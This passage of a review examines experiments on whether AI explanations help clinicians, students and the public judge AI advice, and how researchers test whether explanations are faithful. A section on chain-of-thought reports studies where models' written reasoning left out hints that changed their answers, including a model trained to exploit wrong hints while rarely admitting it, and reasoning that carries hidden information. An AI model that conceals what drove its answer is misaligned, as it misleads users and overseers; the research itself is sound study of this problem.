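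Reasons also made students more certain. Their confidence score could range from 0.2, if they spread their points evenly over the five drugs, to 1, if they put them all on one. Reasons raised the average score from 0.890 to 0.922 when GPT-4o was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong prescription is presumably less likely to ask a colleague about it.

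### Reasons combined with percentages

Some of Khanna and colleagues' students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw GPT-4o's top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues had expected the percentages to protect students from misleading reasons. Instead, reasons cost students more when the advice came as percentages:

| Average points on the right drug when GPT-4o was wrong | Without reasons | With reasons | Change |
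|---|---|---|---|
| Single drug | 10.4 | 7.3 | −3.1 |
| Two drugs with percentages | 18.2 | 11.6 | −6.6 |

They suggest that a figure of 70% leaves room for doubt and that a persuasive paragraph then removes it. The evidence for this is weak. Only the second loss was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two losses differ. The difference between them is 3.5 points, give or take about 6 based on their standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

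Students who saw percentages also did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single drug, with or without reasons. The second drug on their list was probably sometimes the right one, which gave them a hint the others lacked. But when GPT-4o was right, students who saw percentages along with reasons put 91.7 points on the right drug, compared with 95.6 for those who saw a single drug. This experiment does not show that a service should remove percentages from its screens.

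### How accurate the AI must be for reasons to help

Whether reasons improve decisions overall depends on how often the AI is right. At GPT-4o's accuracy, the average effect in Khanna and colleagues' experiment was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points.

Suppose both effects stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, *a*. Reasons then help overall when 6.3*a* > 4.9(1 − *a*), that is, when the AI is right more than about 44% of the time.

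These figures come from the December 2025 version of the paper. An undated version, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the same number of students and decisions but reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It states a net effect of 3.2 points, but its gain and loss figures imply about 1.9. They also imply a break-even accuracy of 52%, so the threshold is better described as "around half" than as 44%.

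The two effects would probably also change with the AI's accuracy. If an AI were often wrong, people might notice and stop listening to its reasons. A weaker AI might also give reasons with obvious mistakes, which would help users catch its errors.

Even a good emergency alert can fall below the threshold, as in the earlier invented example, where only 23% of alerts were true. If reasons had the same effects as in the prescribing experiment, adding them to those alerts would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points. The reasons would still be worth adding if dismissing a true alert were more than about 2.6 times as harmful as accepting a false one, as it probably is for a cardiac arrest.

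The break-even accuracy may also differ between users. In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues split the students by ability and confidence. Able students with low confidence gained 3.6 points from reasons when GPT-4o was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, so reasons would help them only if the AI were right more than about 78% of the time. Weaker students with high confidence gained 14.9 and lost 3.7, so for them the threshold would be only about 20%. The subgroups are small and some of these effects were not statistically significant, but it would be a problem for employers if reasons did the most harm to competent staff who were reasonably unsure of themselves.

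Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons only to weaker users or only when the AI is confident. They estimate that the first policy would raise the average benefit from 3.3 points to 4.7, and the second to 4.4. They tested neither policy, and the standard errors of the three estimates, between 1.3 and 2.1 points, are too large to tell them apart. GPT-4o's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, since it was right in 74.4% of the cases above their confidence threshold and 73% overall.

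They also estimate what these benefits are worth in money. Assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per error, they report that showing reasons to everyone would be worth $1.82 billion a year. This estimate extrapolates from students answering exam questions, and it appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. Multiplying 500 million by $11,000 and by 3.3% gives about $182 billion, a hundred times as much.

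### Heat maps, similar images and written reasons compared

Written reasons may be more persuasive than other formats. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The figures here are from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

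The members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI's prediction. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. One group saw only the prediction and a confidence score. The others saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images, wrote for the prediction.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
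|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction and score alone, written reasons raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. By the same calculation as before, they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the most persuasive format had the highest average accuracy. The differences in overall average accuracy were not statistically significant, but the extra loss from written reasons was.

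People's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but copying the AI every time would have raised it to 83%. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, attributes the improvement to reliance on a good model: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

Three dermatologists rated how correct the explanations were and how much they supported a diagnosis. Poor written reasons still persuaded people. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read written reasons did better than those who saw heat maps or similar images, by about 12 and 9 points. It is very unlikely that they did better by learning from the content of the reasons.

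The reasons seldom mentioned features that were missing from a photograph, and more often cited criteria that it met only partly or unclearly. In one case the AI mistook an abnormal but benign mole for melanoma, and the LLM wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." A layperson could look at the photograph and agree. Doctors do look for asymmetry as a sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too.

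Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade people because they are easy to take in. Users have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare a set of similar images, whereas a paragraph connects what they see to a conclusion. The paragraph may also change what they see. A user who reads that a mole has an irregular border may then see an ambiguous border as irregular.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

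The physicians had a much harder task because they saw a photograph without medical history and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Those who saw only the prediction and score improved by 25.8 points, and those who also saw written reasons improved by 17.7. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance, although news coverage, including Zewe's article, reported that clinicians did best without an explanation.

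Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. The lead author, Orson Xu, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, so she catches a bad explanation. A layperson, he says, uses the same explanation to form an opinion.

The account is sensible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. The physicians diagnosed so few photographs correctly without help that copying the AI's mistakes could not lower their accuracy much.

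Xu and colleagues tried to account for the task's difficulty by also giving it to 320 medical students. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than the physicians. This measure works well for the public's task, where anyone who got a photograph wrong when the AI did must have given the AI's answer. But the comparison between students and physicians partly reflects how much dermatology each group knew, because their task had hundreds of possible diagnoses and a student could ignore the AI's suggestion, make a different mistake and still count as deferential.

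Khanna and colleagues' prescribing experiment gives a further reason for doubt. The students had some medical training, and many had chosen the right drug before they saw any advice. Reasons for a wrong drug still led them to abandon the right one, so knowing the answer was not enough to protect them, at least when they did not know it very firmly.

With written reasons, the physicians' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Among the public, written reasons weakened this link when the AI was wrong. Better-matched confidence is useful even if a physician's first answer is no better, because she can seek a second opinion when she is unsure.

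### Radiologists and three styles of written advice

An experiment with specialists gave more encouraging results. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. Some had no help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three styles: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

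| Style of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses they agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and cases where it was not.)

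Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues infer that the steps let radiologists see where GPT-4 had gone wrong. However, GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it wrote out its steps, so those radiologists had better advice. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every style or wrong in every style, step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with them, 96% with the list and 90% with little or no reasoning. This comparison leaves out some cases where the advice made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes did find an advantage. GPT-4's better diagnoses probably account for part of the gain, and the reasons may account for the rest.

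The last column of the table gives no evidence that radiologists used the steps to catch errors. They agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasons as when they saw almost none. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation contained a mistake, they agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the explanation was correct. Radiologists who judged the advice by its reasons should have agreed less often when those reasons were faulty, unless they had recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

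These rates have two other weaknesses. GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 patients when it gave step-by-step reasons, five when it gave little reasoning and seven when it gave the list, and these were not all the same patients. The radiologists also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the rates include cases where they would have given the same answer without it.

The ranked list did badly even though it resembles the way doctors are taught to reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They cite older research in which people shown a branching diagram of possible causes failed to notice what was missing. Control room operators could make the same mistake if software listed three likely causes of an alarm and the real cause was a fourth.

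The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and the advice with little reasoning averaged 63. A dispatcher with a caller on the line doesn't have the extra reading time that a radiologist reading a scan does, so a format that helped only because of its detail would not help the dispatcher.

### Concepts that users can check

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first detects a small number of features people can recognise, called concepts, and then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. A user who sees the concepts therefore sees everything used in that calculation. The detection step is still a black box, but its mistakes may be easy to spot because a person can look for the same features.

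Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first of two studies, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model looked for six concepts, including time pressure, a warning about a problem and a request for a reply, and was right about eight of the ten emails.

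People without help were right 76% of the time, those who saw only the model's answer 81%, and those who also saw the concepts 83%. The last two figures did not differ significantly. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. The averages imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so seeing the concepts reduced overreliance without obviously increasing underreliance.

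This differs from the pattern in the prescribing and skin experiments, but the evidence for it is thin. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons) and is based on two emails per person.

Another group, who could switch concepts on or off and see how the model's answer changed, were also right 83% of the time. They mostly changed concepts that the model had detected wrongly, as the designers intended. In the second study, 342 people used a similar model to tell two species of sparrow apart. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts improve accuracy only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. They also found signs that people may trust a model less when it detects concepts inaccurately. Lower trust would be appropriate if the model often makes such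 errors, but it could also lead people to reject good answers.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, gives the leading account of why a list of concepts would help people reject wrong answers when a well-written paragraph makes them accept more. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of catching a mistake, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes a wrong answer easier to detect. They tested this by having people look for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. How often people accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues similarly that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform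 either alone, because few explanations let the person verify the answer.

A simple formula captures the idea. Let *q* be the chance, in the user's opinion, that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would expose wrong advice, *b* the benefit of catching a mistake and *c* the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

*q* × *d* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose that catching a mistake is worth 100 units of effort to a user, she thinks the AI is wrong 27% of the time, and a check exposes half of its mistakes. The check is then worth 13.5 units, so if it takes 15, she will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to 10 makes checking worthwhile. But if it also persuades her that the AI is wrong only 15% of the time, the check is worth 7.5 units and she will again accept the advice unchecked. A persuasive explanation can therefore make checking easier and still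 lead people to check less. The reverse also happens. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who trusted the AI less made more use of the evidence it supplied.

The formula also shows that a reason can be quick to check and still not help. Anyone can check in a second whether the two halves of a mole match, but this doesn't protect people because the result is almost the same whether or not the mole is harmless, so *d* is close to zero. The best reason to show a user is one that she can test quickly and that would probably turn out false if the advice were wrong.

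This may explain a seemingly strange result from *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with chest X-rays. Explanations improved performance when they and the AI's advice were both correct or both wrong, and reduced it when only one was correct. Correct explanations of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with the AI. If software says that a patient has pneumonia and points to a real shadow on the X-ray, a doctor who looks will find the shadow and become more confident in a diagnosis that may still be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) did not clearly find the same pattern among radiologists. Those who saw the ranked list accepted wrong diagnoses less often when the explanation was correct (63%) than when it was wrong (80%), though both figures come from a handful of patients.

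The other experiments fit the account reasonably well. In the email study, a person who saw that the model had detected time pressure could reread the message and find none. In the prescribing study, a student could confirm that the patient's cholesterol was high but might not know enough to see that a different drug was preferable. If the account is right, experts should also benefit more from reasons, because they can check them more easily, but the evidence for this is no stronger than Xu and colleagues' results with physicians.

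It suggests that an alert should point a dispatcher to something she can test with one question. If the alert gives the caller's description of slow, noisy breathing as its reason, she can ask the caller to describe the breathing again. A list of weighted acoustic features would give her nothing to ask. However, the check is useful only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the software really did respond to the breathing.

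### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three cognitive forcing designs with simply showing people the AI's advice and an explanation. In one design, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only on request. The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An employer who chose software based on staff preferences might therefore reject the version that prevented the most mistakes.

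Later experiments suggest that asking people for their own answer first gives only partial protection against wrong advice. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, all the students chose a drug before they saw the advice, but those who first chose correctly still lost an average of 14 points when they were given reasons for a wrong drug. Choosing first may have reduced the loss, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

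Xu and colleagues did vary the order. Half of their participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction, and the other half saw the prediction first and later reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for the public and for the physicians. Participants were generally more likely to be deferential when they saw the prediction first, and the largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who saw written reasons. This suggests that experience protects physicians less when they see the reasons before forming a view. The evidence is again weaker than it looks, because the measure of deference suits the physicians' task poorly and because only the half who judged first could see the AI's prediction when giving their final answers. Even so, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's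 prediction.

A drawback of that recommendation is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad, which the studies of overreliance can miss. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who answered first corrected only 10% of their mistakes when the AI was right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, a design that makes them stick to their own answers could do more harm than the overreliance it prevents.

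Forcing also takes time. A radiologist can write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, but a compulsory wait would be indefensible when the call is about a man who may not be breathing. The Copenhagen protocol's instruction to question the caller again is a more practical kind of forcing, because the dispatcher learns more about the patient in the few seconds it takes.

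## Tests of whether explanations match what the model did

An explanation can expose a model's error only if it would have been different without the error. In the invented example, the software learned to detect dispatchers' own instructions to push on the patient's chest. A faithful explanation would highlight those instructions and reveal the fault. If a separate program instead wrote the reasons by searching the transcript for textbook signs of cardiac arrest, it would cite noisy breathing whether the alert software was excellent or useless, and readers could not tell which. Writing those reasons more clearly would not help, and might do harm by making them more persuasive.

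Such an explanation may sometimes look odd when the model is wrong, because a garbled call can confuse both programs, but users can't rely on that. Researchers test explanations by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation or the output changes as it should. They can't compare an explanation with the model's true reasons, because nobody can read those directly from a large neural network.

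### Scrambling the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced these with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the heat maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change even when all the parameters were random, so they could not have been showing what the trained network did. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so those two methods passed the test.

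Looking at the heat maps is a poor way to judge them. With some methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the scrambling, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels it marked as counting for or against the answer. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produced images much like some of the heat maps.

A failed test does not always mean that a method is flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the right label. Perhaps any map has only one place to highlight when a picture contains a single object.

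Passing the test is also a weak guarantee. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 study of AI diagnosis, notes that the test shows whether a map depends on the trained model, not whether the map falls on a lesion.

### Deleting what the heat map marks

Researchers can also delete the parts of an image that a map marks as important and see whether the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this with a model that sorts breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed the most highlighted patches first, in steps of 5%, and averaged the model's confidence across the steps, with a lower average meaning a more faithful map.

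They removed patches in several ways, including painting them black and making the model ignore them altogether. The choice changed the results:

| Order of removal | Average confidence, patches painted black | Average confidence, patches ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout map | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM map | 0.358 | 0.417 |

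A hospital that tested these three maps by covering parts of a scan with black patches would conclude that none was much better than chance. If it instead made the model ignore those patches, it would find all three better than chance and two of them clearly ahead. Poolpol and colleagues prefer the second method because black patches probably make a scan so unlike the training data that the model's confidence collapses whichever parts are covered.

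A heat map can correctly show which parts of an image a model relied on and still not mark the disease. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines of cancers in 1,345 mammogram images. The peak of the Grad-CAM heat map fell on or close to the cancer in 58% of images of non-dense breasts but only 44% of images of dense ones, where white tissue can hide tumours. Differences in the kinds of cancer found in the two groups explained about half of this gap.

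Yet the maps mostly marked pixels that the classifiers used. In at least 94% of images, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing the least highlighted ones. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense. So some of the maps that missed a cancer probably showed accurately that the classifier was hardly using it. A radiologist might dismiss such a map as faulty when she should doubt the classifier.

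Limited evidence suggests that maps can signal errors. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* tested a model that outlines lesions. Across 47 patients, the maps put less of their weight on the lesion when the model's outline was poorer (a correlation of 0.405). A doctor could not use this measure directly, because calculating it requires the true outline. Lesion size may explain part of the correlation, since a large lesion fills more of any map and is usually easier to outline.

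### Why LIME and SHAP rank factors differently

Lists of weighted factors can conflict even when all of them are correct. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. It gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. Each coefficient estimates how much the output would change if one factor changed slightly.

SHAP divides up the difference between this output and the model's average output. Each factor's share is its average effect when the factors enter the calculation one at a time, in every possible order. If φ<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of factor *j*, then

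sum of all φ<sub>*j*</sub> = output for this case − average output.

Suppose a simple model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 17%, compared with 10% for the average patient. Her breathing rate is barely above average, but her heart rate is far above it.

| Invented figures | Breathing rate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in risk for each standard deviation (LIME) | 5 points | 2 points |
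| Patient's distance above average | 0.2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
| Share of the extra 7 points (SHAP) | 1 point | 6 points |

LIME ranks breathing first for this patient and SHAP ranks heart rate first. Both are right, because they measure different things. Heart rate explains most of why the model rates her risk above average, which is what SHAP measures, while LIME measures how much the prediction would move if her readings changed further, and a change in breathing would move it more than an equally unusual change in heart rate. A nurse who sees only "main factors" on the screen cannot tell which ranking it shows.

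The same difference appears in real models. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers grouped ages into bands. The more the grouping changed a prediction, the more SHAP's figure for age tended to change (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76). For LIME the correlation was only about 0.10. LIME's figures also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from sampling alone, so some conflicts between the two methods may be noise.

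Explanation methods conflict far more often in some studies than in others. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compares the rankings from SHAP, LIME and a third method, and reports that no two had a correlation above 0.11. But in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME chose the same top three factors. That agreement doesn't establish that the lists were faithful to the model, since both methods rely on altered cases and could share a flaw.

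Specialists rarely have a good way to resolve these conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no solution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same factors and compare the case with the same baseline, then measuring each method's error. Developers can do this before they install the software, but a dispatcher cannot do it during a call. The Australian clinicians who disregarded conflicting lists and examined the patient were arguably right.

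### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

An LLM can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask the model a question with and without a hint at a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their hints included attributing an answer to an expert and arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the hints.

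In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the test on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity was not the cause.

The researchers then trained Claude to exploit hints at wrong answers. It did so in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. For example, when asked which food or condition increases cancer risk, such a model might follow a hint to "fish" and write a long medical argument for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model may be less able to leave an influence out of its reasoning when it has to work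 through a hard problem in writing.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases the hint affected. These rates depend heavily on how researchers score the text. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures don't prove that newer models are more honest than the two tested in 2025.

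When the hint was the user's own opinion, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. If a triage nurse tells an LLM that she suspects sepsis, it may agree because she said so but cite only the patient's vital signs. She could then mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

Users may also see less than researchers do, because many products show only the final answer and not the model's working notes. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. The notes may be longer and so more likely to contain a keyword by chance, but the gap is large.

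Tests that use hints detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the text justifies an answer the model has already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two others. In one, the model needs to produce text to compute its answer, but the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers can test for this by altering the text. In the other, the exact wording carries hidden information, which a paraphrase would destroy. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them reports a full set of tests for all three kinds. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

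### Using an explanation to predict the model

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that better models may stop falling for hints, which would leave the test with nothing to measure. They asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case, such as a patient who differs only in age. Their measure is

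(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts 70% of the new answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the observer's errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers.

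So the explanations contain some information about how these models decide, but far from all of it. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, although the numbers were still equal.

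The observers were other LLMs, and a dispatcher with seconds to read an explanation might learn less from it. A user who can predict the model's decisions will catch its mistakes only if they also know enough to recognise a bad criterion.

In a related test, researchers ask a model what change to the input would have changed its answer, then make that change to see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the predicted change worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models, so a service should not assume that a bigger model will explain itself better.

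### Reports of the process and evidence for the answer

Given the explanation "The software raised the alert because the patient was gasping," a dispatcher can check for gasping by listening, but she cannot check whether it caused the alert. An explanation can be wrong about how the software reached its answer and still provide useful evidence for that answer.

In the earlier example, hearing the patient gasp raised the dispatcher's estimate from 23% to 60% if the software had not used the gasping, and hardly at all if it had. An unfaithful reason can therefore point her to more new information than a faithful one, though she cannot tell which kind she has. If she hears normal breathing instead, she should doubt that there is an arrest in either case, but she learns that the software made a mistake only if the reason was faithful.

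Heat maps often have the opposite weakness, because they show something about the model's process but may give the user nothing to check. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heat maps the lowest average score of all the explanation techniques they tried. One wrote, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". A developer looking for faults in the model does need information about its process, so an unfaithful explanation is useless to her even if the facts in it are true.

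Checkable evidence can still mislead, because whoever writes the reasons can choose which facts to mention. Suppose there are ten independent signs of cardiac arrest, each present in half of real arrests and a tenth of false alarms, and the software used none of them. A program that searches for all ten and reports one it finds will succeed in nearly every arrest, but also in 65% of false alarms. The dispatcher can confirm that the reported sign is present, but her estimate of the chance of arrest should rise only from 23% to about 31%. If she had decided beforehand to listen for that one sign and then heard it, her estimate should have risen to 60%. A service can avoid much of this problem by choosing the questions before the call, as the Copenhagen protocol does.

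## Experiments with clinicians deciding about acutely ill patients

Most people in the experiments described so far were members of the public, students, or specialists with time to study an image. Fewer experiments have tested clinicians who must decide quickly about very sick patients, and most of those were smaller. These clinicians tended to do best with one clear recommendation. Explanations made little measurable difference, even when they should have revealed that the AI was wrong.

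### A summary of the facts or a recommendation

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether software should give a trauma team recommendations or only organise the facts. The team had to decide whether badly injured children needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

The researchers first asked 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what such software should show. Seventeen wanted the recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient data that the model had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, whereas the Australian intensive-care staff interviewed a year earlier did want evidence that the software worked. Perhaps physicians find a performance figure out of place on a screen they read while treating a bleeding child.

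In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained staff from six health systems each worked through 12 cases based on real patients. The researchers picked cases in which at least one of the two decisions was borderline. A voice recording of about 90 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants then had another 30 seconds, timed by a countdown clock.

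Three of the cases came without AI support. Three came with a synthesis, a display that listed the findings as the voice reported them and marked abnormal values. This is a form of case summary, since it leaves the judgement to the user. In the other six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation about each treatment once the voice finished. The AI was simulated, and nine of the 12 recommendations each participant received were right. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

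One participant had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people. The table shows how often they were right, depending on when they settled on their final answer.

| Support | Settled during the voice report | Settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% right | 55% right |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

Showing participants both the synthesis and the recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no support (95% interval 21% to 170%). The synthesis alone did not differ significantly from no support, and the recommendation did not significantly improve on the synthesis. Neither kind of support slowed participants down. Participants who saw both still did worse than the AI, whose recommendations were correct 75% of the time.

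The experiment was too small to show that a synthesis doesn't help. If unaided staff are right 56% of the time, the interval for the effect of a synthesis runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. If staff with a synthesis are right 58% of the time, the interval for adding a recommendation runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 17. The 816 decisions also came from only 12 patients at one hospital, so a few unusual cases could have affected the results.

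### How much the trauma recommendations changed

The recommendations changed few answers. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Among the rest, 15 answers changed from wrong to right after correct advice, and two changed from right to wrong after incorrect advice. The net gain was 13 in 408 decisions, or about 3 percentage points, whereas accuracy with support was roughly 10 points higher than without it.

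Some participants waited for the recommendation before answering, and it may have helped them. But the answers that people settled on before it appeared were also more accurate than those given with the synthesis alone (64% compared with 55%), although the two displays were identical until then. Part of this gap arises because the table counts corrected mistakes in its other column, which leaves them out of the 64% figure. The rest may be due to chance or a difference between cases, so the recommendations probably improved accuracy less than the main result suggests.

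The same counts allow a rough calculation of RAIR and RSR, because many participants chose an answer while they were still listening. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after right advice, a RAIR of 23%, and kept 29 of 31 right answers after wrong advice, an RSR of 94%. The dermatologists described earlier scored 10% and 86%. The trauma staff were also reluctant to switch, but seem to have been somewhat better at switching when they should. With only 31 cases of wrong advice, that difference could be due to chance.

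Mastrianni and colleagues suggest the late recommendations worked as cognitive forcing, because participants had already formed a view. One emergency physician said a conflicting recommendation was useful even when the AI was wrong "because it forces me to stop and think". Eighteen participants considered the recommendations, but 12 ignored them, some because they knew nothing about how developers trained the system. Some also worried that overriding the system could have legal consequences.

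About half of the first answers came before the voice had described the examination, so designers have to weigh accuracy against the chance to influence the team. A recommendation that waits for the full examination draws on more information and is likely to be more accurate, but it may come after the team has started to act.

### A biased model and heat maps that should have exposed it

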